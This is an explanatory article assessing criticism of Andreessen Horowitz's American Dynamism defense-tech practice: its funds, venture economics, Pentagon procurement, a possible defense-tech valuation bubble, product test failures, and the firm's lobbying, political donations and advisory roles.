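# Criticism of Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism practice: the defense-tech boom, political influence and military AI

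## What is American Dynamism, and what do its critics object to?

American Dynamism is a practice at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that invests in companies the firm says serve the US national interest. Many of them make weapons, drones or military software. Venture capital firms invest in young companies in the hope that a few very large successes will pay for many failures. Critics of American Dynamism range from investors who think its companies are overpriced to advocates of military restraint who object to what those companies make.

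### The firm and the practice

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz in 2009. The firm is usually called a16z, for the sixteen letters between the first "a" and the last "z" of its name. Horowitz recalled in *New Funds, New Era* (2024) that it started with two partners and a $300 million fund. Garfinkle (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's shiny, new $15 billion*, called it the most talked-about and controversial brand in venture capital.

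Partners David Ulevitch and Katherine Boyle launched the practice on January 14, 2022. Ulevitch had joined a16z in 2018 after selling his security company, OpenDNS, to Cisco for $635 million, as Axios reported that year. He made his first defense investment a year later, he said in a 2026 podcast interview, The Full Ratchet's *504. American Dynamism*. Boyle, a former Washington Post reporter, joined a16z in 2021 after working at two other venture firms, Founders Fund and General Catalyst. In *Investing in American Dynamism*, Ulevitch and Boyle (2022) listed the practice's fields as including aerospace, defense, education, housing, transportation, public safety, supply chains and manufacturing.

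The firm already owned shares in several companies that fit the label. It had led an early funding round for the drone maker Skydio in 2016 and first invested in Anduril in 2019, according to a16z's *The Machine Age Fund*. Anduril makes autonomous military systems and has put up more than 300 surveillance towers along the US border. Its other well-known defense holdings are Shield AI, which writes software for pilotless aircraft; Saronic, which builds crewless boats; Hadrian, which runs automated factories that make parts for other defense companies; and the rocket company SpaceX.

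A good part of the portfolio is not military. Flock Safety sells license-plate cameras to police forces and towns, Base Power works on electricity supply, and Mariana Minerals works on mining and refining. The Milken Institute credits the last two investments to Erin Price-Wright, another of the practice's general partners. But a company with commercial plans can shift toward government customers. When a16z first backed Radiant Nuclear, a developer of small reactors, it saw the reactors as a replacement for diesel generators with a large commercial market. Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that he now expects the government to be Radiant's main customer for the foreseeable future, because selling to commercial buyers involves more regulatory difficulty.

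### The money

In January 2026 the firm announced that it had raised more than $15 billion across all its funds. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, put this at over 18% of all US venture capital dollars in 2025 but didn't show how he calculated the percentage. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) cited preliminary industry data showing that US firms raised $66.1 billion for new funds that year. The firm's $15 billion would be nearly 23% of that, so it must have counted differently. By either count, the total equals about a fifth of a year's fundraising by the whole US industry.

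Published figures for American Dynamism's share disagree. Washington Technology's *Andreesen Horowitz, Hadrian and Valinor detail their newest capital raises* gives roughly $1.2 billion, while Hoffman (2026), in *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, describes a single fund of $1.776 billion. The firm's own announcements account for both numbers. Its first dedicated fund, in April 2024, was $600 million, and its second, in January 2026, was $1.176 billion. The smaller figure is therefore the new fund alone, rounded up, and the larger is the two funds together. (The total matches the year of the Declaration of Independence, and Hoffman calls it carefully chosen.)

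Neither figure covers everything the practice has invested. Ulevitch (2025) wrote in *Investing Capital to Defend the Nation* that the practice had put "billions of dollars" into its sectors, though its only dedicated fund then held $600 million. The rest presumably came from the firm's other funds.

### The firm's case for investing

The founding essay, *Building American Dynamism* (Boyle, 2022), is more about government than about war. Boyle argued that American public institutions had lost both competence and trust, with the withdrawal from Afghanistan as her main example, while technology companies had kept improving. She concluded that startups should take on problems that government was failing to solve. She thought venture capitalists judged risk and tracked results better than federal agencies because their pay depends on it. As evidence, she compared the roughly $1 trillion that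 went into US venture-backed companies over two decades with the $6 trillion spent on the War on Terror and in Afghanistan. The comparison is loose because a war and a share portfolio have different aims, and incentives alone do not explain why one turned out worse.

Less than six weeks after the essay appeared, Russia invaded Ukraine. Boyle (2023) said in *How to Win the Fight for America* that she had been warning that startups would give up on defense unless the Pentagon fixed its "laborious, unproductive" way of buying. In her account, the war made defense technology an urgent practical matter and made the firm's bet look obvious.

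The other half of the argument is about China. Ulevitch cited a report from the Council on Global Competition and Innovation which found that the United States led in 60 of 64 critical technologies in the early 2000s but now leads in seven, with China ahead in the other 57. The firm is more concerned about manufacturing than invention. In the podcast episode *China Has Mass. Can America Catch Up?* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2025), the speakers discussed war games in which US forces run out of munitions in a week, and criticized a reliance on small numbers of elaborate weapons. Two of the speakers run Anduril and Hadrian, which sell products meant to address the shortage, so they have a motive to stress it, though the shortage may still be real. Ulevitch argues that established manufacturers are losing ground to companies that combine ordinary hardware with advanced software.

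All of this rests on deterrence, the idea that a country prevents war by being visibly ready for it. An essay that a16z published in 2026 credits nuclear weapons with keeping the great powers out of direct conflict for eighty years, and concludes that "capability prevents catastrophe more reliably than restraint without it." The essay acknowledges that smaller wars continued in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere. It also argues that the long peace held because the consequences of using the bomb were too severe, an explanation that does not obviously apply to the cheap autonomous swarms it discusses later.

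The firm also makes a financial case for the investments, which Ulevitch calls "financially rational" as well as patriotic. Someone might accept the strategic claim that the United States needs more munitions and still doubt that venture funds are a good way to pay for them.

### How a venture fund earns its return

A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions, which the industry calls limited partners, commit a sum to a fund that typically runs for about ten years. The firm charges them a yearly fee and keeps part of any profit. It buys shares in young companies that are not listed on a stock exchange, so it cannot sell them whenever it likes. It usually gets its money back when a company lists on an exchange or a larger company buys it. When there are few of these exits, investors put less money into new funds. Axios gives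 this as the primary reason fundraising by US venture firms fell from nearly $223 billion in 2022 to $66.1 billion in 2025.

The returns are very uneven. Horowitz recalled that when a16z started, investors believed about fifteen of the companies founded or funded in any year would produce nearly all the industry's gains. Suppose, for example, that a fund puts $30 million into each of 20 companies, $600 million in all, and wants to triple its money. If ten companies fail completely and nine only repay what the fund put in, the fund gets back $270 million. For the fund to reach $1.8 billion, the last company has to return $1.53 billion, or 51 times the original investment. If the fund owns a tenth of that company when it sells its stake, the company must be worth $15.3 billion.

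Such a fund therefore has little use for a sound business that grows slowly to a value of $300 million. Boyle said the firm bets on "things that get very big, very fast".

### How the Pentagon buys

The Pentagon is one of the largest customers and one of the slowest to buy. *DoW Contracting for Startups 101*, a guide for founders by three members of a16z's team (McEntush, Hay and Oliver, 2026), explains the process. (DoW is the Department of War, the newer name for the Defense Department.) Here is an outline.

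1. Each military service draws up a list of what it wants to fund. The lists feed a five-year spending plan, which the Pentagon revises every year.
2. Congress passes one law that sets defense policy and another that provides the money. When it misses the September 30 deadline, it can pass a stopgap that holds spending at the old level and tightly restricts new projects. It has done so in every one of the last five budget cycles, typically for two or three months.
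3. A startup usually enters through the research budget. Small-business grants pay $50,000 to $225,000 for a feasibility study, then $750,000 to $1.5 million for a prototype. The Pentagon can also pay for prototypes through more flexible agreements outside its standard purchasing rules.
4. To sell in quantity, the company needs procurement money, which Congress provides separately, and an official willing to sponsor the product. The goal is a program of record: a weapon or system with its own line in the Pentagon's budget, and so a fairly secure source of income.

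Many companies run out of money between the prototype and the large orders, a wait that people in the trade call the valley of death. *Mission-Driven Metrics*, by the defense startup investor Shield Capital, warns that a company may earn no meaningful Pentagon revenue for its first five years and then win a program of record worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense policy outlet, startups can rarely expect to reach a program of record at all. One way around the problem is to subcontract for a prime contractor (a large, established arms maker such as Lockheed Martin), but McEntush and colleagues caution that this often brings lower margins and less control.

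Even after winning a contract, a defense company may wait a long time for revenue. A software company can sell the same finished program repeatedly, whereas a missile company has to build each missile before it can count the revenue. Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that one product might ship immediately while another needs 18 months to set up a factory and suppliers, and that a company's headline contract total can hide the difference. Hoffman asks whether the skills of investors with software backgrounds carry over to such businesses, or whether these investors believe they do because of shared politics. Ulevitch's answer is that automated factories can make hardware at high margins if they produce at a high rate, which in turn depends on having enough orders.

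But Ulevitch said his team has consistently underestimated how large defense contracts become, since one command's purchase can spread to other commands and then to allied governments, and maintenance work can continue for years. The government changed its purchasing rules in late 2025, but in April 2026 McEntush and colleagues judged that it was too early to tell how much difference this would make and left their basic advice unchanged.

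A fund with about ten years to run needs a few companies to grow enormously, but the Pentagon, the customer that could make them grow, may take half that time to decide whether to buy. The decision is also partly political. The a16z guide tells founders to work with sponsors inside the Pentagon to influence budget requests, and to build relationships with congressional staff, rather than wait for the Pentagon to buy. This is ordinary commercial sense for a startup, but it also gives the startup's investors a direct interest in what Congress and the Pentagon decide.

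### The objections

Some investors and business reporters say that defense startups are overpriced because buyers of their shares are paying for government orders that may come late or never. Watchdog groups point to conflicts of interest and scrutinize the firm's political spending and its former partners in government. Ethicists and advocates of military restraint accuse the practice of militarism, saying it treats war as a market to grow and weapons as the first answer to foreign threats. AI safety advocates fear that the firm is rushing AI into military use while opposing rules that might slow the technology down.

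These complaints have different targets. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a survey for the watchdog group The Midas Project, accuses a16z itself of trying to set the rules for an industry in which its own companies behave badly. But the companies it leads with offer AI companions, gambling and financial services, not weapons, so its evidence bears on the firm's judgment and politics, and only indirectly on American Dynamism. Much of the writing about high prices, by contrast, concerns defense venture capital as a whole, in which a16z is one large investor among many.

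A finding about one company also does not automatically apply to its investor. The asset manager T. Rowe Price led Hadrian's January 2026 funding round, and a16z was one of at least eight other participants. If Hadrian's factories performed poorly, that would count against Hadrian first, and against a16z only to the extent that the firm had known of the problems, caused them or ignored them. a16z has a closer tie to Flock Safety, because Ulevitch sits on the board and so shares responsibility for overseeing the company. The interests of a company and its investor can even diverge over share prices, since an investor that bought early at a low price may still make money when later buyers paid far too much.

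## Is there a defense-tech bubble, and do the products match the claims?

Defense technology is in a bubble if investors are paying well above what the companies' likely future earnings can justify. Most of the companies keep their current earnings private, but outsiders can work out how much growth would justify the prices, then compare that with the government's orders and how the products have performed.

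### The money coming in

Venture capitalists invested $19.8 billion in defense technology through 262 deals in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook, which tracks private investment. First-quarter investment had been $5.7 billion in 2024 and about $17 billion in 2025 (Garfinkle, 2026, *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*). In the third quarter of 2026, investment reached a record $37.9 billion across 269 deals, more than double the previous quarter's total (Garfinkle, November 2026, *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter*). The number of deals hardly changed between the first and third quarters, so most of the increase came from larger deals, with the average rising from about $76 million to $141 million.

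Other counts are much lower, presumably because they use a narrower definition of the sector. *Anduril's Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout* (Lazarus, 2026) gave $17.9 billion for all of 2025, roughly what PitchBook counted for the first three months of that year. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) gave $9.6 billion for the same year. All three series show steep growth, but figures from different series can't be meaningfully compared.

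Valuations have risen just as quickly. When Garfinkle wrote in July, Anduril was valued at $61 billion, Shield AI at $12.7 billion and Saronic at $9.25 billion. Anduril has since let current and former employees sell shares at a price that implies a valuation of about $90 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). In November, Shield AI announced a valuation of $28.8 billion and the purchase of Echodyne, a radar maker (Shield AI, 2026, *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion*). The new valuation was more than double the company's value in March, though only $1 billion of the $2.5 billion it was raising was new funding at that price (Bishop and Cook, 2026, *Shield AI to buy Bill Gates-backed radar maker Echodyne*).

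A valuation like this is extrapolated from the sale of a small stake. Anduril capped its October offer at about $1.3 billion, or 1.4% of the company, so the price reflects what some buyers would pay for a few shares, not what anyone would pay for the whole company. Still, investors seem willing to accept demanding terms. In July, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) reported that the ideas under discussion included having investors commit in advance to a second round at a higher price, possibly on condition that Anduril met certain financial targets. Anduril said at the time that it had not decided on any future financing.

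### What the prices assume

Early-stage defense startups have sold shares at valuations of 17 to 50 times their yearly revenue, according to Garfinkle. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, told Lazarus that the established arms industry trades at 2 to 2.5 times revenue. Lockheed Martin's multiple is slightly lower, at about 1.8, based on its $130 billion market value in July and 2024 sales of roughly $71 billion. At 50 times revenue, a startup with $10 million in yearly revenue would be valued at $500 million. At Stephens's multiples, it would need $200 million to $250 million in revenue to reach the same valuation.

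If the company's revenue doubled every year, it would reach that level in four to five years, and the investors who paid $500 million would only break even. To triple their money, they would need revenue to reach $600 million to $750 million.

Anduril's revenue in 2025 was $2.2 billion, so a $90 billion valuation is about 41 times revenue. To support that valuation at the established industry's multiples, Anduril would need $36 billion to $45 billion in annual revenue, or 16 to 20 times as much. Lazarus reported that Anduril's revenue grew 110% in 2025. At that pace it would reach the required revenue in about four years, and at 50% a year in about seven. The multiple also looks less extreme against expected revenue, because another year of 110% growth would bring revenue to about $4.6 billion and the multiple to just under 20.

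Anduril has more than doubled its sales in a year, so investors ought to pay more per dollar of its revenue than they do for Lockheed Martin's. If much of its product is software, it may also keep more of each dollar as profit. A high price-to-revenue multiple reflects how much future growth investors have already paid for, which does not prove that there is a bubble, and Anduril's recent sales give them more reason to expect that growth than they have with most companies.

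The harder problem is how many companies can grow like this at once. Stephens thinks venture investors are pricing the sector as if it will produce 20 Andurils. Anduril was worth $61 billion when he said so, and 20 companies at that value would be worth $1.22 trillion. At 2 to 2.5 times revenue, they would need $488 billion to $610 billion in annual sales. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a $1.14 trillion defense policy bill for fiscal 2027, but that total also has to cover soldiers' pay, fuel, bases and everything the Pentagon buys from its existing suppliers. Sales to allies would help, but not enough to make room for 20 such companies.

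Estimates of the typical multiple vary widely. Stephens spoke of "50, 100, 200x" for companies in the middle stages of growth. In *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the 'new normal'*, Lazarus (2026) wrote that some companies were raising money at 50 or even 100 times expected revenue, a higher price than the same multiple of revenue already earned. Neither estimate comes with a list of companies, so it is hard to know how common the extreme cases are.

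### Why investors might overpay

Stephens blames an oversupply of venture money. Many funds want shares in the same few promising companies, he told Garfinkle, and the best way to win a deal is to offer a higher price. The startup then has to grow enough to justify that price, in a business where growth is slow. It may burn millions of dollars a month without a single production contract. Investors overlook this while enthusiasm lasts, but once they start asking about revenue, the company may have to raise money in a down round, selling new shares for less than the last ones.

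It could also sell itself to a larger company. But Stephens told Lazarus that founders won't accept an offer below their last valuation because "there's too much ego", so he expects most of these companies to fail. If he is right, a high valuation can hurt even a startup with a decent product, since it rules out the modest sale that might have saved it.

Some outside evidence supports this account. Javaheri and Waldock (2026), in *Who's Funding Defense Tech?*, a PitchBook research note, counted 140 defense technology funds run by 83 groups of investors. That is a lot of bidders if, as Stephens predicts, there will only be "a couple of new credible players". Mina Faltas, who runs the investment firm Washington Harbour Partners, told Garfinkle that the market reminded him of 2021, the height of the last venture boom. He thinks AI has made investors nervous about ordinary software companies,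 and that some have moved their money into defense without knowing the field. Aidan Madigan-Curtis of the venture firm Eclipse described "tourist investors" who care more about a company's previous backers than about what it can do. Neither named a16z, but other investors are likely to treat backing from such a famous firm as a recommendation.

Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, agrees that there is "a bit of a bubble". He told an audience in June that about 90% of the returns in any fashionable sector go to the top two companies, and that startups chasing very high valuations set targets they cannot meet. Schimpf and Stephens both have something to gain from saying this. If investors grow more cautious, Anduril's smaller rivals will have more trouble raising money and will be cheaper to buy, and Founders Fund will face less competition for deals. But a general loss of confidence could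 also lower Anduril's valuation. Their description of how funds bid against each other is believable because Stephens does this for a living. Their view that Anduril is among the few companies worth the money deserves more suspicion, particularly because its valuation rose by almost half in the four months after Schimpf's warning.

### How much the government is buying

Federal spending on these companies is growing, but from a low base. In fiscal 2025, the money the federal government legally committed to spend on national security companies with venture capital or private equity backing rose 22% to $4.3 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY '25* (2026). The figure comes from the National Security 100, a yearly ranking by the Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry group that took the contract data from the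 software firm Pryzm. It therefore seems to cover the ranked companies and not every startup that sells to the government. It also includes companies backed by private equity firms, which usually buy more mature businesses.

PitchBook's investment total for the first quarter of 2025 was about four times the $4.3 billion federal total. Some gap is normal, because the two counts cover different companies and investors pay now for factories and research that should bring in sales later. But the average startup may receive less than the $4.3 billion suggests, because Anduril probably accounts for a large share of it. Anduril's 2025 revenue equals half that amount, although some of it came from foreign governments.

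Orders have picked up since. Anduril has won an Army counter-drone contract that Lazarus puts at $20 billion and a Navy shipyard contract that Dina puts at up to $2.9 billion, though such headline totals are often ceilings that the government may never reach. The war with Iran has also made the munitions shortage much harder to dismiss. Schimpf said that US forces fired roughly 850 Tomahawk missiles in four weeks, more than nine years' worth at the Pentagon's replacement rate of about 90 a year. But RTX, an established contractor, makes the Tomahawk, so startups will win those orders only if the Pentagon decides to buy something else instead.

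*'If you don't act now, it will be existential'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a July report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the Pentagon's major weapons programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability and will probably take longer in future. Twelve years is longer than a typical venture fund lasts. That average covers the largest programs, and a small drone should arrive much sooner, but Shield AI still had no program of record in July, when investors already valued it at $12.7 billion. Tyler Sweatt, who runs the defense software company Second Front Systems, expects the delay to push companies into a wave of mergers within about six months. Shield AI's purchase of the radar maker Echodyne shows that owners will sell when prices are high, but Stephens's prediction is about offers made after prices fall.

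### Tests and combat

The companies' valuations are also based on the assumption that their products work. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that several Anduril products had failed in tests. During a Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software failed, and sailors warned of a risk to life. A ground test that summer damaged the engine of Anduril's pilotless jet, Fury, and an August test of its Anvil drone interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. The Journal also reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets.

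Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Saronic drone boat and one made by its competitor BlackSea had collided during a Navy test off California after one of them stalled.

Anduril told the Journal that setbacks like these are normal in weapons development and do not point to basic flaws in its technology. This is a reasonable answer for the engine and the fire, since engineers test prototypes to find faults, and a company that never failed a test would probably be testing too little. A count of failures is also hard to interpret without the number of tests and a comparable record for older contractors, whose new weapons often fail too. The answer is weaker for Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones in war. But the drones of 2024 may be a poor guide to the current ones, since both sides keep changing their electronic jamming and manufacturers have to adapt.

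There is much less public evidence from the war with Iran. Tech Times reported in June 2026 that Saronic's vessels had joined active combat. That means a military was willing to use them beyond trials, but it does not show how well they performed.

Shield AI points to more recent progress. In October 2026, its Hivemind software followed directions from an F-22 fighter pilot and coordinated several uncrewed aircraft in flight. Its chief executive, Gary Steele, expects the company's own pilotless jet to go from conception to first flight in under two years. Osmonbekov compared this with Lockheed Martin's F-35, which began development in 2001 and flew in 2011. The comparison overstates Shield AI's advantage, because the 2011 flight was that of the first production aircraft, and a test version had flown in December 2006. Steele argues more convincingly that his engineers can take more risks because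 there is no pilot aboard to be killed.

A working prototype is also some way from a product that a factory can make in the thousands, which is what a16z says the country lacks. An analyst quoted in *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) said that in 2026 startups would have to prove they could turn their funding into production at scale. Anduril is putting a five-million-square-foot drone factory in Ohio, but a factory's size measures what the company has spent. The number of working weapons it produces and the cost of each would be much better evidence of production at scale.

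### Reasons to wait before judging

Ali Javaheri, the PitchBook analyst who co-wrote the count of funds, thinks it is "way too early" to call the boom a bubble. In his view, people who do assume the Pentagon will keep buying as slowly as it always has, even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is trying to speed it up. If Hegseth succeeds, sales that now look ten years away could come in five, and today's prices would be easier to justify. But Javaheri also says that drones and battlefield AI look especially crowded. Several of a16z's best-known defense companies compete in those fields.

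Other investors argue that a defense company's finances improve with age. Morgan Hitzig of Overmatch Ventures told Garfinkle that defense companies must spend heavily at the start but can sell more with very little extra effort once their product has proved itself. If so, valuing a company at a multiple of its early revenue would understate its potential. This holds only for companies that win a lasting place in the budget, which most will not.

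The broadest defense of the boom is that the public gets a good deal from it. *Venture Capital and National Security*, a November 2026 Hoover Institution paper by Dan Berkenstock and Maggie Gray, describes venture-backed startups as a privately financed reserve of companies the military can draw on, "with investors carrying much of the early cost and risk". If a startup spends $100 million of its investors' money on a drone that nobody wants, taxpayers have lost little or nothing. Had the Pentagon paid for development, as it traditionally does, they would have lost most of that money.

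This argument works well for companies that fail. It is weaker for those that succeed, because investors who have paid 40 or 50 times revenue will want to recover their money from the customer through high prices or very large orders. *The Warfighter's Pipeline*, an earlier Hoover essay by Berkenstock and Chung, also limits the claim. It argued that funding for innovation will not create a lasting industry by itself, and that Pentagon program managers need good reasons to put new companies' products into programs of record. It would measure success by the number of new capabilities that reach the troops, not by the amount invested.

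A bubble might also leave something useful behind, as the telecoms bubble of the 1990s left fiber-optic cable that later internet companies used cheaply. Garfinkle thinks today's hype could benefit national security for decades. But a weapons factory is harder to preserve than unused cable, because without orders it soon loses its trained workers and suppliers. Some of the designs and engineers would move to other companies. How much factory capacity survived would depend on whether the Pentagon or an allied government placed orders.

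### Who would bear the losses

If prices fell sharply, the investors who bought last would lose most, including the newest venture funds and the institutions whose money they invest. Employees would suffer too, because venture investors usually hold shares that are paid out first when a company is sold. If the sale price is low, the staff's ordinary shares can end up worthless. Anduril's October offer let its workers take some money out before any such fall.

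a16z is on both sides of this. It was an early investor in Anduril, and in May 2026 it led a $5 billion round together with Thrive Capital at the $61 billion valuation. If Anduril's value fell to $30 billion, the early shares would still show a large profit while the newest would have lost half their price. The firm would also go on collecting its yearly fees. And it owns part of SpaceX, which went public in June. Stephens says that anyone who invested in space technology but missed SpaceX probably lost money, and he expects defense to follow the same pattern. So he could be right about the bubble, and a16z could still do well out of it.

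Taxpayers bear some of the risk despite the Hoover argument. The Office of Strategic Capital, a Pentagon office that lends to companies in fields it considers important for security, is seeking more than $20 billion for fiscal 2027 and could lose money on loans to companies that fail. The military would also have a problem if a supplier went bankrupt, because drones already in service would still need spare parts and software updates.

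## Does the firm help shape the decisions its investments depend on?

The prices investors have paid for defense startups make sense only if the Pentagon buys far more from new companies, and a16z is trying to make that happen. It lobbies and gives campaign money, and one of its founders advises the Pentagon. Critics often conflate three claims: that the firm stands to make money from a policy, that someone from the firm holds a public role touching that policy, and that someone improperly influenced a decision. Nobody disputes the first, and anyone can check the second. The third is the most serious and would require different evidence, such as proof that an official favored a weaker bid or that an adviser took part in a matter that ethics rules barred him from.

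### Lobbying and campaign money

According to congressional filings reported by The American Bazaar, a16z spent $950,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and $1.49 million in 2025 by August. By then it had slightly outspent the venture industry's trade group, while Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, had spent $120,000. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, puts a16z's total for 2023 to 2025 at $6.24 million, which implies about $3.5 million for 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure. The firm spent $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026, a somewhat slower pace.

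Most of the lobbying concerned AI and cryptocurrency. The watchdog group itemized $385,000 that a16z paid to outside lobbyists in early 2026, and only $25,000 was for work on the Pentagon's purchasing rules. But the companies a16z invests in also lobby for themselves. In the same quarter, Anduril paid $60,000 to Cornerstone Government Affairs, which also works for a16z, to lobby on the defense budget and the yearly defense policy bill.

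The campaign donations support similar priorities. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend without limit, and it backs candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Election filings show that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). They gave another $25 million between them in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). The Revolving Door Project lists $25 million from Andreessen and $50 million from a16z, but these figures probably include the same gifts, so adding them would overstate the total.

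The firm also gave $47.5 million to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC, and its affiliates for the 2026 midterm elections. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* cites a New York Times analysis which found that a16z had given more than $115.5 million in all. That was more than George Soros ($102.9 million) or Elon Musk ($85 million) gave, according to the Latin Times, which linked the spending to AI and crypto. If the analysis counts the founders' gifts as the firm's, the two super PACs account for about 84% of the total.

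a16z's election spending is good evidence that it wants to influence AI and crypto policy, but much weaker evidence that it wants to influence weapons policy. A member of Congress grateful for the firm's help in an election might listen more carefully when it calls about drones, but that is a guess.

### The campaign to change how the Pentagon buys

a16z has campaigned openly on defense purchasing. In September 2025, Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025), in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform*, launched an initiative to write five changes into that year's defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act. They wanted the Pentagon to:

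- look for commercial products before ordering custom ones;
- manage related products as a portfolio, so that officials could buy what works now and not what someone chose years ago;
- change how it judges bidders' past performance, so that it rewards merit over incumbency;
- count more companies as "non-traditional" contractors, which face less red tape;
- give its purchasing staff better reasons to take risks.

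All five would help a16z's companies. For instance, a rule that gives weight to past work favors Lockheed Martin over a new drone maker with few completed contracts. The changes would also help startups that a16z does not own, and the military might get better equipment sooner. Ulevitch and colleagues based their case on factories, jobs and deterrence, and compared the existing system to Soviet central planning. They did not list the firm's defense holdings.

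The government changed its purchasing rules late that year, but it is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed, because many other people wanted the same thing. Ulevitch and colleagues quoted one of them, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, who wanted to blow up the system instead of "tweaking it". The firm had a financial interest in the changes and campaigned for them lawfully. Showing that it influenced the bill would take drafts of the text and some record of who asked for which words.

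### Former partners in government

Several people have moved from a16z into the Trump administration. Scott Kupor, a managing partner for more than 16 years, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner for four years, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow at the firm, was acting chief AI officer at the health department before he left for OpenAI. Andreessen sits on the president's science and technology council.

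None of these jobs involves buying weapons. Krishnan's came closest to the firm's interests because so many of its companies depend on AI policy. Collin McCune, the firm's principal lobbyist, moved in the other direction. He worked for House committees until 2022, according to filing data in ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)*. A former White House official told Bloomberg that McCune has a veto over any AI proposal, but the claim comes from one unnamed person and is about AI rather than defense contracts.

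### Andreessen's seat on the Defense Policy Board

Hegseth named Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board on June 29, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). Hegseth had removed all the previous members in April 2025, saying the department needed "fresh thinking", according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*. The 15-member board advises the defense secretary, his deputy and the Pentagon's policy chief. It does not award contracts, but the Department of War lists the policy implications of "force structure and modernization" among the board's subjects. That covers what kinds of ships, aircraft and weapons the military should have, which affects demand for what a16z's defense companies make.

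The Department of Defense (2025) published the notice renewing the board ten months before the appointments. The notice requires members, who are unpaid apart from travel costs, to give advice "free from conflict of interest". This is standard wording that the Department of Defense (2023) also used under President Biden, though some critics treat it as a promise that Hegseth broke. The phrase sets a duty for each member but does not bar people with defense investments from joining.

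Members from outside government serve as special government employees, a category for temporary experts and advisers. Federal law forbids them to take part in any "particular matter" that affects their own finances. The term covers a contract with Anduril or a rule aimed at drone makers, but usually not broad policy that affects a large and varied group.

Committee advisers also get an exemption, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees*. They may advise on a rule that affects the whole industry they work in, provided it has no special effect on their employer. The exemption does not cover shares or other ownership. Andreessen co-founded his firm and presumably owns part of it, so the exemption probably helps him little. For example, he would have to step aside from a discussion of drone-purchasing rules if it affected a16z's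 holdings.

The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* suggests that Andreessen might have to step aside so often that he would have little left to advise on. It seems at least as likely that he would step aside too rarely, because the law is strictest about narrow decisions, which the board rarely handles. If the board discussed whether the military should rely less on a few expensive ships and more on thousands of cheap drones, a member could argue that this is broad strategy and stay in the room, although the answer could be worth more to a16z than any single contract.

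Special government employees usually report their finances on a confidential form, so the public cannot compare Andreessen's holdings with the subjects he advises on. The Next Web called his appointment legal and found no suggestion that he had done anything improper. His seat gives him a public role that touches his firm's interests, but nothing so far shows that he has misused it.

Other board members also have such ties. Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* reported that at least eight of the 15 members had close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments. It compared the board with that of 2003, when nine of 30 members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts over two years. That board's chairman resigned amid allegations of a conflict of interest.

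The two counts, eight of 15 (53%) and nine of 30 (30%), measure different things. The newer one includes Norm Coleman, a lobbyist for Saudi Arabia, who would meet the older definition only if he also had ties to a contractor. It also includes a former Raytheon executive and people at consulting firms whose clients Responsible Statecraft does not name. The board may well be closer to the industry than it was in 2003, but comparing these percentages can't establish that.

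### The overlap with Trump Jr.'s fund

In August 2026 the Guardian reported that a16z had invested in at least three major defense contractors, including Anduril and SpaceX, alongside 1789 Capital, the venture fund that Donald Trump Jr. joined after his father's election. According to Raw Story's summary of the main findings, *'Here to raid the cupboards?'* (2026), Anduril's federal funding rose from about $760 million to about $1.25 billion between comparable periods before and after the change of administration. Scott Amey of the watchdog Project on Government Oversight asked whether some advisers were there to gather information or push contracts that would help their employers or clients. Neither a16z nor the Pentagon replied to requests for comment.

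Andreessen's seat on the board cannot explain the 64% increase in Anduril's federal funding. He had been a member for only six weeks when the Guardian published, so nearly all of the money must have come earlier. Anduril's total revenue also grew faster than its federal funding, more than doubling in 2025, though the periods do not match exactly. But federal commitments to investor-backed security companies rose only 22%, so Anduril did much better than its peers.

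Anduril might have done better because its products were better, wars raised demand, or officials wanted to please the president's family, and the total is consistent with all three. A better test would compare Anduril with similar companies that have no Trump investor, or look at the bids it beat. The timing also does not rule out influence in other ways, since Andreessen Horowitz's founders began donating to Trump in 2024.

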